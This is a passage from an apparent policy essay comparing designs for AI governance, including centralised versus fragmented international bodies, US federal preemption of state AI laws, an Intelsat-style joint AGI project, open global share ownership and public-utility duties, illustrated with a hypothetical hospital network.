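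ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer delays before public release would shrink it less, and might even widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But American companies would keep improving their models in private during those delays. Delaying release is therefore the form of restraint easiest to reconcile with the race against China, but it would give a few companies longer exclusive use of the most capable AI. Forethought thinks such exclusive use is one of the conditions that could help a small group seize power.

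## Can many rule-makers work under common rules?

An agreement to slow AI development needs somebody to write its terms, check who is keeping them and settle disputes. If one body does all of this, it gains great power over AI. If dozens of governments and agencies each do part of it, their rules may contradict one another, leave gaps or repeat the same work, which critics of plural authority call fragmentation. Several proposals try to avoid both dangers by giving a few functions to one body and dividing the rest.

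### One international body or many?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for an answer in the history of treaties and international organisations. They define centralisation as putting an issue under a single umbrella body, and fragmentation as a patchwork of organisations that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Most fields fall between the two. The World Trade Organization (WTO) governs most international trade, while hundreds of separate agreements govern the environment.

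They compare the two arrangements on six criteria. A single body does better on political power, because separate ones can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. HFCs do not destroy the ozone layer, but they are potent greenhouse gases, which climate negotiators were trying to reduce. No body had authority over both problems, and countries did not agree to cut HFCs until 2016, when they amended the Protocol.

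The WTO has so much power that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues treat this as evidence of what a central body can achieve. A pluralist could reasonably see it as a warning, because governments created the WTO to regulate trade and it now limits environmental policy too.

Centralisation is also more efficient and makes it easier to take part. Separate bodies each need their own staff, meetings and reports, and AI bodies compete for the same few technical experts. If 12 bodies each met four times a year, a charity following them all would have to attend 48 meetings a year. A large company could do that more easily than a patients' association or a poor country.

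One argument against a central body is that it would be slow and brittle. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut, although the talks also covered subjects such as services and patents. Once a central body exists, it may fail to adapt, and a public failure could discredit later and better proposals. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, though the richest can afford to send people to every forum.

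A central body must also choose between having more members and having stricter rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept most of its commitments non-binding so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The states that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept strict rules, so a body that included them all might be able to require little of its members.

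Cihon and colleagues think either arrangement could do better on the last two criteria, forum shopping and policy coordination. They conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. Since they expected fragmentation to continue, they recommended monitoring whether the various bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. This conclusion is sensible, but it rests on examples of what can go wrong under each arrangement rather than a systematic comparison of how often things go wrong in centralised and fragmented fields.

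### Forum shopping

When several bodies could deal with an issue, a government can "forum shop" by taking it to the one most likely to give the result it wants. In a long dispute over intellectual property, the UN Conference on Trade and Development tried to take up the issue, but richer countries pushed it to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most of the successful moves of this kind, so having several forums may help powerful countries most.

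Weaker parties sometimes benefit too. Campaigners against landmines lost patience with slow talks in one UN forum and helped start a separate process, which produced the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The campaigners got a strict rule by going ahead without some of the states whose agreement mattered most.

Opponents of state AI laws in the United States have also tried to block them through Congress, the White House and a federal agency. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of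 a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

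### Which conflicts have happened?

Two laws can differ without conflicting, as long as obeying one doesn't mean breaking the other. California requires developers of frontier models to report most critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. A developer that reports everything within 72 hours satisfies both.

Computing thresholds differ in the same way. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations would have extra duties in Europe and none under the American bill. The difference makes the rules harder to follow, but the company could still obey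 both sets.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call current AI rules an incoherent patchwork because lawmakers treat AI variously as a product, as infrastructure and as a platform. They compare AI to Bitcoin, which American authorities treat as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for trading rules. A Bitcoin owner can still pay the tax and obey the trading rules, which suggests that a patchwork can be tolerable. Gaps in the rules are more serious, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that most regulators look at AI only once people are using it, after developers have made the design choices that matter most.

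The AI Act divides authority within Europe too. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most uses. The Act classes emergency triage as high-risk, so a triage agent in a European hospital will have to meet standards for testing, records and human oversight. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody yet knows how consistently the authorities of 27 countries will apply these duties.

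Many of the American conflicts industry describes are also still predictions. At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned that states could define AI products differently and that some services might withdraw from states with costly rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports an existing conflict that Schruers described. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. A company could not obey both requirements if the restrictions were strict enough, but these laws cover online services in general, not AI specifically.

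CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. States enacted only 131 of them, about 12 per cent, so the number of bills is a poor guide to the rules companies face. CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which its own economist assumed, so that figure does not measure what differing state laws have cost.

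The conflicts that have clearly occurred are over who may make the rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law that relies on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, though Governor Jared Polis had had doubts about the original law since signing it. Connecticut, by contrast, passed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA asked the governor to veto it.

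The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added another set of promises in September 2026. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

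A voluntary promise cannot override a state law, but it can duplicate the law's requirements. The FRONTIER Act also deals with outside audits, and future state laws may too. If three authorities insist on separate audits, a developer must pay for three examinations of the same model, rather than one if they accept a common report. A company that dislikes a proposed law can also point to the accord and argue that legislators should first see how it works. An overseer whom the president appoints will be a weak check on a president who wants a favour from the companies.

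Four days before the accord, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announcement set up talks rather than rules, so there was nothing in it that could conflict with European or state law. Two participants can agree more easily than 190, and these two have authority over the leading frontier developers. But everyone else would have to accept terms they had no part in writing.

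### What climate and internet governance suggest

Defenders of parallel rule-making reply that it lets governments try different rules and copy the successful ones. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". His bill would require AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would protect whistleblowers. But states learn from such experiments only if someone compares the results. To find out whether 72 hours is a better reporting deadline than 15 days, officials would have to check which state heard about more real dangers in time to act, and how many hasty reports turned out to be wrong.

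Climate governance provides some evidence of such learning. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol took its approach of setting targets with timetables from an earlier treaty on air pollution, and the Kyoto negotiators then took it from Montreal. However, the approach worked much better for a few chemicals with affordable substitutes than for fossil fuels, so copying a successful rule does not guarantee success.

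Parallel systems can also survive the loss of an important member. When the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, California's carbon market, which had been linked to Quebec's since 2014, kept operating. As Cihon and colleagues point out, a fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. But the parallel systems for climate have survived without bringing down worldwide emissions, which were higher in 2024 than when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. The HFC case supports both sides, since separate treaties caused the problem and the members of one treaty eventually fixed it without a central authority.

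Separate organisations set the internet's technical standards and manage its addresses, and its networks have worked together for decades. States have made much less progress on limiting cyberwarfare. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses many of these matters but has no mandate to negotiate agreements.

The difference is probably what each party gains by breaking a common rule. A network that used its own addresses would cut itself off from the others, so it has a reason to conform without being forced. But a state that hacks its rivals while they hold back may gain an advantage. Many rule-makers could therefore probably agree on a format for AI incident reports, because everyone benefits from using the same one. A pause in training is more like a limit on cyberwarfare, and needs an authority or agreement strong enough to deal with a party that cheats.

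The internet also combines single and plural control. Thousands of independently owned networks use one worldwide system of names and addresses. Designers of AI governance have proposed similar combinations, but they disagree about which part should be under single control.

### Federal floors and state rules

Under nested authority, a higher body handles problems that cross borders, and lower bodies handle the rest, as in the Ostroms' irrigation systems. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes a version that American governors proposed in November 2026. The federal government would oversee national and international risks, and states would govern the use of AI in fields they already oversee. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be a federal matter, while a state could set rules for AI used in triage at the hospitals it already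 licenses.

Congress has considered two ways to draw this line. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would block state AI laws for three years. Fiefia objected to such a freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The same representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate organisations that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy.

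In November Trahan proposed turning the federal rules into a floor, which states could exceed. Suppose federal law requires a safety audit every 12 months, one state wants an audit every six months, and another would accept one every 24. If the federal rule is a ceiling, every developer is audited at most once a year. If it is a floor, the stricter state gets audits every six months and the other state gets them every year. A developer can meet every requirement with an audit every six months.

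A floor works well when rules differ only in strictness. But suppose one state requires hospitals to keep triage records for five years so that patients can challenge decisions, while another requires hospitals to delete them after one year to protect privacy. Each state can call its own law more protective, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it is unclear who would decide between them. A federal agency with that power could gradually replace the states' rules with its own. Courts would be more independent, but the states might wait years for a ruling.

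State governments are a serious check on Washington because they have their own voters, taxes and courts. Democrats won six more governorships in November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress, and cite a report that some incoming House committee leaders opposed a special committee on AI because it might take over part of their work. Officials' attachment to their own offices, which Madison relied on, can therefore also prevent useful coordination.

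### One trainer and many sellers

Another proposal would give one project the sole right to carry out the largest pretraining runs. The project would also test its models for catastrophic dangers, but could do nothing else. More than five companies would adapt the models, build products and sell access to them. Companies within the country or alliance would no longer race to train the largest model, and the project could not sell products, lobby politicians with its profits or decide how customers use AI.

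Competition between the sellers would not protect customers from the project itself. In the earlier calculation, the largest yearly burden a supplier could impose on the hospital network was b + S/T, where b was the burden at the supplier's best rival and S/T was the yearly cost of switching. Easy switching between sellers makes S small. But if the project charged every seller an extra $1 million for each hospital customer, b would rise by that amount, and the network could not avoid the increase by switching sellers.

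A regulator could cap what the project charges, but would find it harder to control how the project used its own models. The project would need AI systems to help with research and safety testing, so its staff would have the newest models before anyone else. The government that created the project would have to watch it closely, and could be tempted to use those models for its own purposes. Unless other countries accepted limits too, the project would still be racing against their projects.

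### Shared ownership by states

Several governments could own the single project together. The main precedent is Intelsat, an international organisation that 11 Western-aligned governments and their partners began to set up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the technology to proceed alone but chose a joint system, partly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

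Members invested money, paid for the service and voted in proportion to their use of the system. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. But important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as budgets or launches lasted 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

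Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969. Its first agreements were temporary. The permanent ones took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent. The Soviet Union set up a rival that stayed small. Regional satellites and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note labelled as work in progress, adapts this model. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Other countries could join, or could receive shares and cheap but restricted access if they agreed not to train frontier models.

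The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, and any four of those eight could block a major decision. The United States could also block any decision alone. How much it could decide without the others would depend on who decided which matters were major.

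The project would reinforce these votes with technical controls. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, the founders' leaders would all have access to switches that could shut them down, and unlocking the model's weights would require two-thirds of the founders. These controls offer more protection than a promise, but a government can surround a data centre on its own territory and try to disable the switch.

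The Intelsat precedent is least useful for predicting whether a leading country would later accept less control. The United States accepted a smaller vote in 1973 after its allies had become stronger, as everyone had expected. AGI could instead widen the gap between the leading country and its allies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI rapidly improved itself, the first project to build AGI could become powerful enough to be in effect a world government. Forethought therefore wants several democracies to share control under a temporary agreement. But a country that had gained control of such a project would have little reason to renegotiate, and nobody could easily force it to. The ban on outside training would also have removed the rivals that might have resisted.

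### Shares for anyone

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies but letting people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. The government where a company is based would regulate it and could forbid it to release a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize it. Each foreign government could buy perhaps up to 20 per cent of the shares.

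This approach relies on company law and property rights, which already exist and have survived many disputes, while a new international body would take years to create. Foreign investors would gain if the company succeeded, so their governments might feel less need to race or sabotage it. If the host government tried to take the company over, influential investors at home and abroad would have a reason to resist. Bostrom also suggests a technical safeguard in which data centres run only while enough countries keep sending approval, so that two-thirds of the countries together could stop them but no single country could.

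Bostrom argues that his plan would spread ownership more widely than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. He compares their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96 worldwide, and he estimates that share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92. If his estimate is right, share ownership is more equal, but both numbers describe extreme inequality. People without savings would have almost no influence under his plan unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

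Owning shares may not bring much control either. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. His numbers are only illustrative, and he hopes that votes would be widely spread, but founders who want to keep control would have good reason to choose a similar structure.

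The investors' self-interest could also work against safety, because they would lose money if a government ordered a long pause, just as they would if it seized the company. Bostrom does not say whether one company or several would be better. With several, each has less power, but one that holds back may lose sales to the others, and the race continues.

### Public-utility duties

A government can also let the owner of an essential service keep it but impose duties towards everyone who depends on it. K. Sabeel Rahman, an American legal scholar, argued in *The New Utilities* (2018) that this tradition of regulation should extend beyond water and electricity to other services that are expensive to duplicate, that many other activities need, and whose owners can exploit people who cannot go without them. The last condition is close to the republican idea of domination.

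*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* applies similar rules to each layer of the AI industry. One rule separates business lines. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, American railways could not carry most goods from companies in which they had a stake, so they had no reason to give those companies better service. A similar rule could stop cloud companies from selling their own AI models. Google would have to split its cloud business from its models and probably sell its stake in Anthropic.

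A milder rule is equal treatment. The owner could keep both businesses but would have to serve all customers at published prices, on the same terms as its own divisions. This is harder to enforce than separation, because a regulator has to watch how the company behaves, which is usually harder than checking whether it owns a forbidden business, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. But separation alone would not stop an owner from refusing a customer or charging everyone too much, so regulators may need to combine it with equal treatment or a limit on prices.

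Interoperability rules, which require different companies' systems to work together, would make it easier for customers to switch providers. Telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when they moved to a competitor, and similar rules could require AI companies to accept instructions in a common format. A public cloud service could be an alternative to private ones, though public computing capacity is currently far too small to support frontier models.

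Utility duties also create a problem that railways seldom had. A developer that must serve everyone may have to serve someone who wants a model for cyberattacks. The law would need exceptions for dangerous uses, but the developer could abuse them to refuse a competitor. An independent body would have to review refusals quickly, and the largest companies would have strong reasons to try to capture it.

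### Comparing the designs

| Design | What is single | What is plural | Who can stop abuse by the single part | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested authority | National rules for risks that cross state borders | State rules for particular uses | States, courts and national voters | Someone must decide where national authority ends |
| One trainer, many sellers | Training of the largest models | Products and services built on them | The government that licenses and monitors the trainer | The trainer and that government have the newest models first |
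| Intelsat for AGI | A jointly owned project with a monopoly on frontier training | Member governments, their votes and the location of data centres | Any four founding members, on major decisions | The strongest member may ignore the others once it has AGI |
| Open global investment | The host government's rules, and the developer if there is only one | Shareholders, and developers if there are several | The host government, voting shareholders and countries that host data centres | Influence follows wealth, and investors may resist safety rules |
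| Public-utility duties | The regulator, and often the owner of an essential layer | The businesses that depend on that layer | Legislators and courts, and the regulator in the case of the owner | A duty to serve everyone can conflict with safety |

Two of the designs, the single trainer and the Intelsat project, would reduce the number of frontier developers to slow the race. They make sense only to someone who fears the race more than the power of the remaining project. Nested authority and utility duties would keep the present developers and could begin with ordinary legislation. They would do less to slow the race, but a government could correct mistakes in them more easily.

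### Utility duties for the hospital network

Suppose the imaginary hospital network pays its supplier $4 million a year, of which $3 million is for access to a frontier model and $1 million is for the triage and record-keeping applications. A rival company buys access to the same model for $3 million and could provide equally good applications for $900,000, so it offers the network both for $3.9 million. The supplier then raises the price of access for outside companies to $3.8 million but keeps its own package at $4 million. The rival now has to charge $4.7 million and loses the sale, although its applications cost less.

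An equal-treatment rule would make the supplier's own application division pay $3.8 million for access too, but the money would stay within the company. The division could keep selling the package for $4 million and record a loss of $800,000, which the model division's extra income would cover. A regulator would have to examine the company's internal accounts to prove unfair treatment.

If the law barred model suppliers from offering their own medical applications, the supplier would have none to favour. The network could change its triage software without changing the underlying model, and application companies would compete on equal terms. The supplier could still charge all of them $3.8 million, so the network would also need a price limit or a second developer with a comparable model.

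A duty to serve would stop the supplier from cutting off the network because it disliked the new owner, which was one reason OpenAI gave for planning to leave Cursor. It would not protect the network from a government order like the one that suspended Fable 5, or settle how the triage agent should weigh waiting time against pain. A state health authority could set that rule for every application on the market after hearing from nurses and patients.
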